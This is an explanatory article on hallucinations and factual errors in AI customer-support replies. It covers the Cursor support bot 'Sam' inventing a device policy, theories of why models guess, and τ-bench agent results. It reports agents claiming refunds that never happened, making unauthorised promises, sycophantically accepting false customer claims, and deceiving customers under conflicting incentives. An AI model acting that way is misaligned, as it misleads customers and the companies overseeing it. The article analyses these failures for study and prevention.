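# Factual errors in AI-written customer emails and support replies

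## What counts as a factual error, and how reply systems work

Companies use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft or send replies to customers. Some of these replies contain factual errors, such as a return deadline the company never set, a delivery date from somebody else's order, or a refund that nobody issued. Researchers call many such errors hallucinations. The word has no settled meaning, but a workable definition for customer support is a statement presented as fact that is false or not supported by anything available to the model. Sometimes the model invents a detail, and sometimes it receives the right rules but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

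In a much-discussed case from April 2025, customer support for Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the company Anysphere, invented a login policy. Users had noticed that Cursor logged them out when they switched devices. CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* reports that one user, known online as BrokenToasterOven, asked customer support about it. According to Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, the emailed reply from "Sam" described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the supposed rule as "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

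Cursor had no such rule, and Sam was a bot. *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that several customers received the same false information and some cancelled their accounts. Michael Truell, Anysphere's co-founder and chief executive, posted a correction on Reddit: "We have no such policy." He blamed a front-line AI support bot, apologised, and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. eWeek attributes the logouts to a security update, which fits Truell's account but is more definite. It also reports that the company refunded affected users and began to label AI-written support replies.

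A customer had reported a fault, and the reply falsely presented it as a rule, so anyone who believed the email had no reason to report the fault again. Nothing in the text would have made a reader doubt it, because the explanation fitted the symptom and the email carried a human name.

### A return request with one right answer

A reply can be wrong without any invention. Take an online shop with this order in its records:

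- a kettle at full price, $40
- a lamp on sale, $45
- delivery, $5
- order date 20 November, delivery date 22 November

On 28 December, day 36 after delivery, the customer writes to return everything and asks for all the money back. The shop has four rules:

1. Customers may return items within 30 days of delivery.
2. Customers who order from 15 November to 24 December may return items until 15 January.
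3. Sale items earn store credit only.
4. The shop refunds delivery only if it refunds every item to the card.

The return is in time because the customer ordered on 20 November, inside the holiday period, even though the 30 days ran out on 22 December. The customer gets $40 back on the card for the kettle and $45 in store credit for the lamp. Because the lamp's money does not go to the card, the condition in the fourth rule is not met, and the shop keeps the $5 delivery charge.

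Two wrong replies are easy to write. One is a refusal: "We accept returns within 30 days of delivery. Your order arrived 36 days ago, so we cannot take it back." The other is too generous: "Your order falls in our holiday return period, so we will refund the full $90 to your card." Both sound like competent customer service, and both begin with something true. The refusal denies the customer $85 in cash and credit. With the $90 refund, the shop pays $5 it did not owe and $45 in cash that it owed only as credit.

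### How a message becomes a reply

A reply system is mostly ordinary software that calls a language model at one or more points. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in live use. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes another at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. The two systems go through much the same stages but differ in how much the model decides.

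First the system processes the incoming message and the earlier thread to identify what the customer wants. In Wu and colleagues' workflow, a single model call assigns the request one of seven labels, rewrites the message as a search query and lists the account details that the case requires. For the kettle order, that list should include both the order date and the delivery date.

The system next searches the knowledge base, the company's collection of help articles, policies and internal procedures, and gives the model the passages it finds so that the model answers from them. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *ShopEase* (2026), a design for a support system, notes that a model on its own may have no access to a company's current information. Wu and colleagues combine the results of a keyword search and two searches by similarity of meaning, then have another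 model reorder them. *LLM-Friendly Knowledge Representation for Customer Support* (2025) describes a system at Airbnb that fetches internal workflows matching the customer's question, along with data about the case.

The knowledge base contains rules, while facts about a particular customer are in the system of record, the database that holds the authoritative details of an order, account or payment. The model reaches it through tool calls, which are requests to other software to look something up or carry out an action such as a refund. Gupta and colleagues write that support agents typically have between five and fifteen such tools. They recommend that one tool gather related facts, such as the carrier's tracking status and the company's own order record, because a model that has to make two calls may make them in the wrong order or drop the first result. They also cut each tool's output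 down to the fields the model needs. This is sensible, but someone has to foresee which fields those are. If a returns tool supplies the delivery date but not the order date, the model can't apply the holiday rule.

The two designs then differ in how the model drafts the reply. In Wu and colleagues' system, code fixes the sequence of steps. A rule engine checks the account fields against each policy's conditions, and a policy matches only if all its conditions hold. Matching policies and help articles go into a single list of candidates, each with an identifier, a record of its origin and the actions it permits. The last model call selects from that list without looking up facts elsewhere, asks the customer to clarify, or hands the case to a person. Nubank's agents have more freedom because the model chooses the next tool to call after each result. It works within "routines", step-by-step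 procedures that the company based on its instructions for human staff, and adapts pre-written templates where they exist.

The tighter design leaves less room for made-up facts, but the system still has to reason. No help article contains the figures $40 and $45 for this customer, so either a model or code has to work them out.

The system checks a reply before sending it. Some checks are ordinary code, such as those in Wu and colleagues' system that cap the number of clarifying questions and enforce the conditions for a handover. Nubank adds mandatory compliance checks, and its agents may confirm an outcome only after a tool has returned an explicit success. The system then either sends the reply or escalates, which means handing the case to a human employee. Gupta and colleagues want the employee to receive the full context of the conversation so that the customer does not have to start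 again.

The customer sees only the finished text, so a refusal of the kettle return reads the same whether the search missed the holiday rule, the look-up left out the order date, or the model had both and failed to use them. Nubank therefore logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call, and Wu and colleagues use stored traces to find out whether a failure began in the search, the ranking or the final choice.

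### What email changes

In agent-assist, the model drafts a reply and an employee decides whether to send it. An autonomous reply goes to the customer without a person reading it first, as Sam's did. Both arrangements can be used for email and live chat, but a live chat customer is waiting at the screen, which leaves little time for the model to write a reply or for an employee to review it.

Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured response times in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*. On OlaBench, their test set from real customer-service sessions at ByteDance, GPT-5.2 took about 18 seconds to complete a response, Kimi K2 Thinking about 37, and the team's own model about 6. Their model was faster partly because it answers first and writes out its reasoning afterwards, so the operator can cut the reasoning off. This is a reasonable trade-off for chat, but reasoning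 that comes after the answer can no longer correct it.

An email system doesn't need to make that trade. It can take several minutes to run a second search or a separate check of the draft, and it can hold doubtful cases in a queue until a person can review them.

Email is harder in other respects. People tend to put several questions into one message, and a reply that answers the first correctly may miss the rest. Even the short request about the kettle order asks what happens to the kettle, the lamp, and the delivery charge. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) describes a drafting tool designed to address this problem. The tool instructs a model to turn every request in the incoming email into a question for the recipient, and the model drafts a reply only once it has the answers. In this form of agent-assist, the facts come from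 the employee, so the tool guards against missed questions more than against the employee's own mistakes.

An email is also a lasting written record. Customers can forward it, quote it in public as Cursor's users did, or hold the company to it, as when a tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong account of a refund policy. A mistake in an email tends to go uncorrected for longer than one in a chat, where the customer can object at once. Someone reading an email may act on the mistake before writing again.

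### The kinds of error

For anyone who has to build a check, the useful way to sort errors is by what one must consult to expose them.

| Kind of error | Example from the kettle order | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | "We only accept returns in unopened boxes." | The company's actual rules |
| Wrong account fact | "Your order arrived on 12 November." | The system of record |
| Claim of an action never taken | "I have refunded $40 to your card," when no refund has gone out | The log of tool calls |
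| Unauthorised promise | "We will refund your delivery as a courtesy." | The limits on what support may offer |
| Wrong conclusion from true rules | "The 30 days have passed, so we cannot take it back." | All the relevant rules, applied to the record |
| Misleading omission | "You can return both items until 15 January," with no mention of store credit | The rules, read against what the customer asked |

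AI systems often invent a policy to explain something to a customer. Gao and colleagues show a case much like Cursor's, in which a user asks about a missing "Gold Coins" section of an app and one version of their model makes up a "system policy" to explain why it is missing. In the same reply, the model guarantees that certain risky workarounds will work. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a detailed rubric that counts an invented fee, deadline, required step or technical limitation as a false claim, even if the agent adds it to a genuine charge. The rubric also counts any statement that the customer cannot have something the policy grants. By that standard, the flat refusal of the kettle return is a false claim even if its premises are true.

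Claims about actions are easier to test, because the system either made the tool call or did not. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, distinguishes between claiming an action that is absent from the log and falsely claiming that the whole task is complete. An agent may start a refund, receive an error from the payment software, and still report the refund as finished. A checker that looks only for a tool call would miss this false report, which Nubank's requirement of an explicit success is meant to catch.

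An unauthorised promise such as "We will refund your delivery" is hard to call true or false, because it becomes true if the company honours it. But it falsely implies that the company has already agreed to the refund. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal essay, cites a British business whose AI chat assistant made up an 80% discount, after which the customer placed an order worth more than £8,000. The story comes from an anonymous post in a legal-advice forum in February 2026, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. Gao and colleagues treat "overcommitting" as a business risk separate from hallucination, which seems to me right in some cases but not all. An offer beyond the agent's authority needs a check against permissions, while an invented discount scheme needs a check against the facts as well.

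Wrong conclusions are the hardest errors to spot, since every rule in the reply may be real. *HAD* (2025), which sets out a taxonomy for software that detects hallucinations, calls them factual inference errors and includes confused time periods and misread events. Such errors are not rare in the test set that Gao and colleagues collected. Of its 1,000 hallucination cases, which experts labelled in past sessions, 321 involve misuse of retrieved results and 54 involve a logical inconsistency. These counts don't measure how often each error occurs in service, but they show that a system can be given the right passage and still answer wrongly.

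The sources disagree about omission. *HAD* classifies the loss of key details as a factual error. Under the rubric in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, an omission is never a false claim, and neither is a true statement, even a misleading one. This narrow rule makes grading more consistent and suits a study that needs to establish outright falsehood. But for a company, an omission can still mislead customers. A customer who asked for money back and reads that both items are returnable until 15 January will expect $45 on the card for the lamp. It makes sense to count such a reply as a factual error but record it separately, because a checker that goes through the draft sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong.

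Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, because a reader who sees "I am not sure" has been warned. Only 35% of the 91 research papers they audited define the term that way. The distinction is sound, but it does not make hedging a good reply. Albumentations (2026) gives a customer's report of four rounds with OpenAI's AI support, in which the replies were full of "may", "could" and "typically". They restated general programme terms, and the system never checked the customer's account or passed the case to a person. Proper abstention means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. In customer service, it is of little use unless someone who can find the answer then takes over.

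### Grounded versus true

A statement is grounded if the documents and records that the model received support it, and true if it matches the company's actual rules and the customer's actual account. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguishes faithfulness to the input from factuality.

Suppose the shop's help article dates from the previous winter and gives 31 January as the end of the holiday return period. The shop has since moved the date to 15 January without updating the article. If a model finds the article and writes "you can return your order until 31 January", the statement is grounded in the article but false. A customer who posts the parcel in December won't notice the error, but one who relies on the email and posts it on 20 January will be too late.

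Conversely, a statement can be true but ungrounded. A model that finds no article may write "30 days" because many shops allow that, and happen to be right about this shop's ordinary rule. This still counts as a hallucination, since the same guess would be false at a shop that allows 14 days.

Wu and colleagues treat stale help articles as normal, because products and policies keep changing and the articles may lag behind. If an article gives a wrong date, a check that compares the draft with that article will pass the date every time. A more capable model would also repeat it, and the error will persist until somebody edits the article.

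## Why models invent policies, prices and promises

An out-of-date help article can explain a wrong date in a reply, but not Cursor's one-device rule, which the model made up. The best-developed account of why models do this comes from three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first stage of training makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that developers then test models in a way that favours guessing. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature in April.

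"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with a test of DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model. Asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### Writing text and judging it

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, a yes/no test they call Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are valid texts from the same source as the training data, and half are plausible errors picked at random.

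A base model can take this test without extra training if the examiner counts a "yes" whenever the model gives a text more than a certain probability. Roughly speaking, a model that imitates its training text well and writes no errors would also pass the test, so a model that fails the test must write errors. The exact relation is:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text written by the base model is an error.
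- err_iiv is the share of the yes/no test that the model gets wrong, with 1/|E| as the probability above which a text counts as a "yes".
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors among all plausible texts.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between how often the model writes such texts and how often they occur in reality.

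The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. If the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|, that error appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The model can also go wrong by giving valid texts too little probability. If it is well calibrated, it still writes low-probability texts about as often as they occur in reality. When |V| is much smaller than |E|, there are too few valid texts at that level to account for all the low-probability texts it writes, so the rest are errors.

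Suppose a restocking fee is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, and the base model has no information about which. One statement of the fee is true, 99 are false, and the model gives each a probability of 1%. That is just below the threshold of 1/99, so the model answers "no" to all 100 statements. It is wrong only about the true statement, but that statement makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No statement lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/99, or about 0.99, and the model names a wrong fee 99 times in 100.

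A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make none of these errors, but it would imitate its training text very poorly, because people who mention a fee usually state it. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss as the model's higher probabilities are scaled up or down together. If δ is not close to zero, pretraining can still reduce the loss by rescaling those probabilities, so it tends to push δ down. By the same bound, a model that makes no errors about unlearnable facts must be badly calibrated.

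### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling patterns from examples and apply them to new words, but birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

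Facts seen once can predict errors about facts never seen because they indicate how much remains unseen. That idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample occur only once, then about a fifth of the next items drawn will be new.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections. One of them, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. The theorem also shows that some calibrated method can reduce its error rate to roughly the seen-once share, so the bound is close to the lowest error rate that pretraining alone can achieve.

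According to Kalai and colleagues, later empirical work largely supports the relationship, but it doesn't explain models' well-known tendency to invent references. Books and articles tend to appear many times online, in reference lists, on web pages and in CVs. The proposed explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is plausible, and it means that a model can get a fact wrong even when the fact is mentioned often.

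### A company's own rules

A company's rules are among the hardest facts for a model to get right. Many are private, so they never entered the training data. Others are too recent to be in it, like the shop's change of date from 31 January to 15 January. The rules are also arbitrary, since nothing about kettles or Christmas makes one date more likely than the other.

The 20% example gives no figure for such rules. The theorem assumes that people ask the model the same mix of questions as its training data contains. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when that assumption fails, as it clearly does when a customer asks about an unpublished refund procedure.

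The model has learned typical company policies well. Many shops accept returns within 30 days and require the original packaging, and many software licences limit the number of devices. Pretraining captures recurring patterns like these almost as easily as spelling. A model without the company's rule therefore tends to write the usual one, in the usual wording. This may be where "one device per subscription" came from.

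Invented rules will therefore often be right where a company follows custom and wrong where it doesn't. Anyone testing a support system should ask about the unusual rules first, because a model that is guessing will seem well informed when asked about the 30-day window.

The theorem applies much less once the right document is in the prompt. If the article contains "until 15 January", the model only has to copy the date, which is no longer an unlearnable fact. A model that copies reliably makes almost no mistakes on the yes/no test, and the bound then permits an error rate of zero. So if a system had the article and still gave the wrong date, the theorem doesn't make that error unavoidable. It also doesn't predict that a model with both deadlines in its prompt would refuse the kettle return, which is a failure to combine rules.

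### Whether invention is inevitable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, arguing that no model of any size can be free of hallucination. In their main proof, they list all possible models and inputs, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one input.

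OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The paper gives a trivial example of a system that uses a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. On this view, only base models have to hallucinate.

The two sides define hallucination differently. Mohsin and colleagues count any output that differs from the truth, which would include "I don't know", and in another of their proofs the model may output only 0 or 1. If a hallucination has to be a statement presented as fact, OpenAI's reply is correct. But it has little practical use in customer support, because a system that answers only from a fixed table will pass most customers to an employee. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) conclude in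 *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that if the impossibility proofs hold, the practical aim is to manage and disclose hallucination rather than eliminate it. The aim in customer support is much the same even without the proofs, since a company has to decide how many questions to leave unanswered to avoid a false reply.

### Why guessing survives later training

In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and make fewer false statements. This stage need not preserve calibration, so the theorem no longer implies that errors are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guessing to how developers grade models.

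Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 of them, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a one in four chance of being right. The first model answers "I don't know" to all 40 and scores 60%. The second guesses, gets another 10 right and scores 70%. It ranks higher despite making 30 false statements, because the test scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but it also gets slightly fewer questions right, so it ranks lower on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still rank that answer below a fair one that contains a hallucination.

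For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues also ran an experiment on SimpleQA in which each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood. Otherwise, the model abstained. The published scores give the share of right answers, and readers can use them to calculate the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
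|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the change, but it would raise a score that deducts a point for each wrong answer. With GPT-5, right answers fell by 7 points and wrong ones by 30. Most companies that answer customers would probably accept that trade if they had staff to handle the questions the model leaves unanswered.

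Accuracy scoring certainly favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues infer that it makes models guess, because developers choose data and methods by their scores. This inference is the weak point in the argument, as they don't trace any particular model's guesses to the tests its developers used. GPT-5-mini abstains often even though OpenAI competes on the same leaderboards, so the pressure to score well can't be decisive. Still, high accuracy and heavy guessing do occur together. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy yet on a knowledge benchmark, at 57%, but gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten questions beyond its knowledge, according to the blog Live in the Future.

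A company can create the same incentive without a leaderboard if it chooses its support system by the share of cases closed without an employee. Each escalation then counts as a failure, while a confidently invented answer counts as a success until the customer writes back.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it answers a question it should decline. The paper traces "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and finds that the model declines by default. Features for a known entity, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, inhibit this default, so the model answers. If such a feature becomes active when the model lacks the facts, the model still answers and invents something.

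The tracing method behind this evidence gives a satisfying account for only about 25% of prompts, according to *Seven Mental*, a web summary of the work. But a separate group had found similar features in Gemma 2, a Google model. By shifting the model's internal state in one direction or the other, they could make it invent facts about unknown entities or refuse questions about known ones.

This kind of misfire seems likely when a company is well known but its rules are not. The model's training data contained the company's name thousands of times, but not its refund procedure. A typical support prompt also opens with the company's name, before any customer question. This link is an inference, because none of these studies tested company policies. If it is right, a model with no documents in the prompt should invent more policies for famous companies than for obscure ones, which would be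 easy to test.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked three small models 784 questions and recorded each model's internal state just before its first word. A simple classifier then used that state to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. It outperformed a classifier that used only the question by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

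Kazei then pushed the internal state towards refusal. On Qwen, this could make every answer open like a refusal, but only about a third actually refused, and the rest went on to answer. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact. The push seems to control how the reply opens, but not the knowledge behind it.

All 147 of Qwen's refusals came on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. On obscure older facts, it was wrong about two thirds of the time and never refused. Qwen refused because of the date in the question, not merely because it didn't know the answer. A customer's question such as "What is your return deadline?" names no year, so a model that doesn't know the answer may not refuse.

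*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It compared how strongly each model favoured its most likely way to start an answer with how strongly it favoured its most likely way to start an abstention. The difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, so the models carried a signal that something was missing. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

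A model processes a prompt in successive layers, and Nguyen and colleagues found that a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, determines whether it answers or abstains. The components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. This appears to be why models give unsupported answers. Moderately amplifying the abstaining components cut unsupported answers from about 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but it raised needless abstentions from 32% to about 42% of answerable ones. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not remove all the unsupported answers.

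*Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar split in Llama 3.1 8B between the model's representation of whether a question has an answer and its tendency to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. I see no real conflict with the Kalai account, which explains why training would leave a model's tendency to answer stronger than its tendency to abstain. But the models in these experiments are far smaller than the ones companies now use for support, and the study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about the kettle return.

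### Pressures particular to customer support

Support systems add to the pressure to invent answers. Companies tell the model to be helpful and to resolve the case. These instructions include no penalty for a false reply, so they resemble a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". Training can have the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that optimising their model for service quality raised its hallucination rate. Adding "only answer if you know" may help, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person despite having that instruction.

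Customers also make false assumptions. Suppose the buyer of the kettle writes, "Since you offer free return shipping over Christmas, please send me the label," but the shop has no such offer. A correct reply has to contradict the customer before it can help, and a model that confirms the offer to keep the exchange smooth makes an unauthorised promise. Post-training may push models towards agreeing with the customer. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, and Müller and colleagues note that raters prefer answers that agree with them, citing earlier work that found systematic sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, in five deployed assistants.

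The same tendency can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a false one. It may do so when a customer replies "No, your colleague told me 60 days", even though the customer has supplied no evidence. Müller and colleagues warn that a model that seems to be responding to a correction may only be accommodating the user. In a long email thread, the false figure then appears in the company's own earlier message, and the model may repeat it.

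The wording of a question can also imply a false premise. A customer who asks "Why does your app log me out when I switch devices?" wants a reason, and to someone who doesn't know about a bug, a policy will seem the most natural one to give. Cursor's rule and the Gold Coins "system policy" were both answers to questions of this kind. The honest answer is that nothing in the documents explains the problem, but that doesn't give the customer the reason they asked for.

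Direct measurements of how models handle false premises in customer support are hard to find, but programming offers a rough parallel. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave coding models 270 requests that no program could satisfy, and the models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of them. In 1,547 responses to solvable requests, they wrongly refused only once. Rates of invention ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Step-by-step reasoning did not by itself prevent invention. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, which reasons before it answers, invented code for 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for a non-reasoning model of the same size. A customer who asks for a discount that doesn't exist is making a similar request, although a shop's rules are usually easier to look up than the limits of a programming task.

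Retrieval can cause a subtler error, because a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. Suppose the kettle was a present and the recipient asks whether she can return it without the order number. The search finds the holiday returns article, which gives the deadline but doesn't mention gifts. The model writes, "Yes, gift recipients can return items until 15 January." The date comes from the article, but the model made up the permission, which is easy to miss because the date is correct.

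Two of the three test sets Nguyen and colleagues used resemble this case. One pairs questions with passages that lack the answer, and the other removes a document the answer depends on. Search also doesn't remove the grading incentive, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a test that marks answers only right or wrong favours a guess whenever the search returns no clear answer. The right reply to the kettle's recipient would give the deadline, say that the article does not cover gifts, and pass her question to someone who knows the rule.

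## Why replies fail when several rules must be combined

A model can have the kettle order and all four of the shop's rules in its prompt and still wrongly refuse the return. The answer depends on a series of small decisions, and one mistake can make the whole reply wrong.

### The kettle return, step by step

To answer the customer's email of 28 December, a model has to:

1. Recognise that the customer wants to return both items and get all the money back.
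2. Look up the order date, the delivery date and the price of each item.
3. Find all four rules.
4. Choose the holiday deadline over the ordinary 30 days.
5. Compare 28 December with that deadline.
6. Decide how to refund each item: the kettle to the card, the lamp as store credit.
7. Decide whether to refund delivery, which depends on how the shop refunds the two items.
8. Write the reply with the right amounts.

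If the model has all the facts, the refusal goes wrong at step 4. The next comparison is correct, since day 36 is later than day 30, and the model never reaches the refund rules.

The $90 reply gets the deadline right but goes wrong at step 6, where the model treats the lamp as a full-price item. The model then applies the fourth rule correctly to this false premise, since the shop would also refund delivery if it were refunding both items to the card. One mistake therefore produces two wrong amounts, and an employee who checks the delivery refund against the rest of the email will find them consistent.

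A model that ignores the holiday rule can still make the right decision about a return deadline. If a customer received a parcel on 22 November and writes ten days later, the return is within the deadline with or without that rule. A company that tests its system only on such requests won't find the problem.

### How errors add up

If a reply takes n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. Ten steps all succeed 82% of the time at 98% per step, and 60% of the time at 95%. To get 95% of ten-step replies right, a system needs to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

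Errors are independent when an error at one step makes errors at the others neither more nor less likely. That is rarely true of customer emails, because some are harder than others. If each of ten steps is right in 98% of emails, the share of replies that are entirely right ranges from 80%, if no email contains more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fall on the same 2% of emails. The formula's estimate of 82% is close to the bottom of that range, so it is fairly pessimistic.

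The formula can also overestimate accuracy if the 98% comes from testing each step alone, because in a real chain a wrong result at one step becomes the input to the next, as with the delivery charge. But a later step can lead the model to fix an earlier error. If the shop's refund software rejects a card refund for a sale item, the model can correct its mistake before it writes to the customer.

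### A test built from chains of rules

The best-known tests of this ability are the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family. Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents, launched the first in June 2024, according to its *τ³-Bench*. It had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. In each task, the agent being tested uses tools that change a database while talking to a customer played by a language model. The agent passes if the database ends up in the state the task's creators specified. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added telecom support, where the customer also has to operate a phone.

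τ-bench also introduced pass^k, the probability that a system completes the same task correctly in all of k independent attempts. With four attempts per task, a task that the agent solves three times adds 75% to the average for pass^1 and nothing to pass^4. This strictness suits customer service, where many people ask the same question and all of them need the right answer.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) added a harder test set in a fictional bank. Earlier tests largely gave the agent its rules and tools at the start, but in this one the agent has to find them in 698 documents, including product descriptions and internal procedures. The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each, and the longest requires 33 calls. The agent can't use 51 of the tools until it finds them in the documents.

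In one task, the owner of a design studio asks an agent to recommend one business checking account and one savings account. Three accounts of each type meet her requirements, so the choice depends on current promotions. The October and November promotions in the documents favour different accounts. The simulated date is 14 November, two days after the October promotions ended. An agent that relies on an October notice makes much the same mistake as one that applies the 30-day rule to the kettle.

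Shi and colleagues tested six model set-ups, with these best results:

| What the agent had | Best pass^1 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 2.3% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | 11.9% | GPT-5.2 |
| A way to search the documents | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 |
| Only the documents the task required | 39.7% | Claude Opus 4.5 |

In the last row, the agent didn't have to search or ignore irrelevant documents, yet it still failed 60% of the time. For GPT-5.2, having the right documents raised the score by only 7 points, from 25.5% to 32.7%. Better search would help, but most of these failures come from how the model applies the rules once it has them. Reasoning before answering made a large difference, as GPT-5.2 scored only 15.7% with the right documents but no reasoning.

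### The same tasks fail again and again

The best pass^4 among agents that had to search was 13.4%, from a GPT-5.2 set-up with a pass^1 of 24.7%. If every attempt at every task had a 24.7% chance of success, pass^4 would be 0.247⁴, or about 0.4%. The actual figure is more than 30 times higher because successes and failures cluster on particular tasks.

The published pass^1 to pass^4 scores are enough to work out how many tasks this set-up solved zero, one, two, three or four times.

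| Successes in four attempts | Actual number of tasks | Number expected if all attempts had the same 24.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 14 | 41 |
| 0 | 57 | 31 |

The agent reliably solved 13 tasks and never solved 57. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 always solved 26 tasks and never solved 43 when it was given the right documents.

Clustering is partly helpful to a company, because testing can show which kinds of request a system handles reliably and which should go to staff. But one trial of each request is not enough, since a single run of this set-up would solve about 24 tasks, only 13 of which it would solve every time. Running the model again, or taking the most common of several drafts, is also unlikely to fix tasks that it fails in the same way each time.

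*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether an agent could learn from its failures on the same 97 tasks. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, failed all four attempts at 84 of them. The researchers then gave agents a memory. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule it could look up next time. With this memory, Claude Sonnet 5's pass^1 rose from 24.8% to 39.7%, and Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks at least once.

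The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the agent retried exactly the same tasks, which is easier than applying a lesson to a new customer. Even so, 62 of the 84 tasks remained unsolved. A correction apparently helps only if the agent draws the right rule from it, finds that rule later and carries out all the other steps.

### Four ways to go wrong

Shi and colleagues had language models explain each of the agents' failed attempts, then grouped the explanations. They describe four common types of failure, which together make up a little under half of the total. The shares are approximate because they depend on the models' explanations.

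Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient search account for about 23% of failures. For example, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assume the customer means credit cards and recommend several, although the documents describe referral bonuses for other accounts too. Asking the customer a short question or searching more broadly would have avoided the error.

**Interdependent products (about 14.5%).** A customer wants the highest interest on savings. Some documents advertise a bonus rate for pairing a savings account with a particular credit card, and many agents recommend that pair. But another account's basic rate is higher by more than the bonus. Each fact in the recommendation may be true, but the agent has compared the bonuses instead of the total rates.

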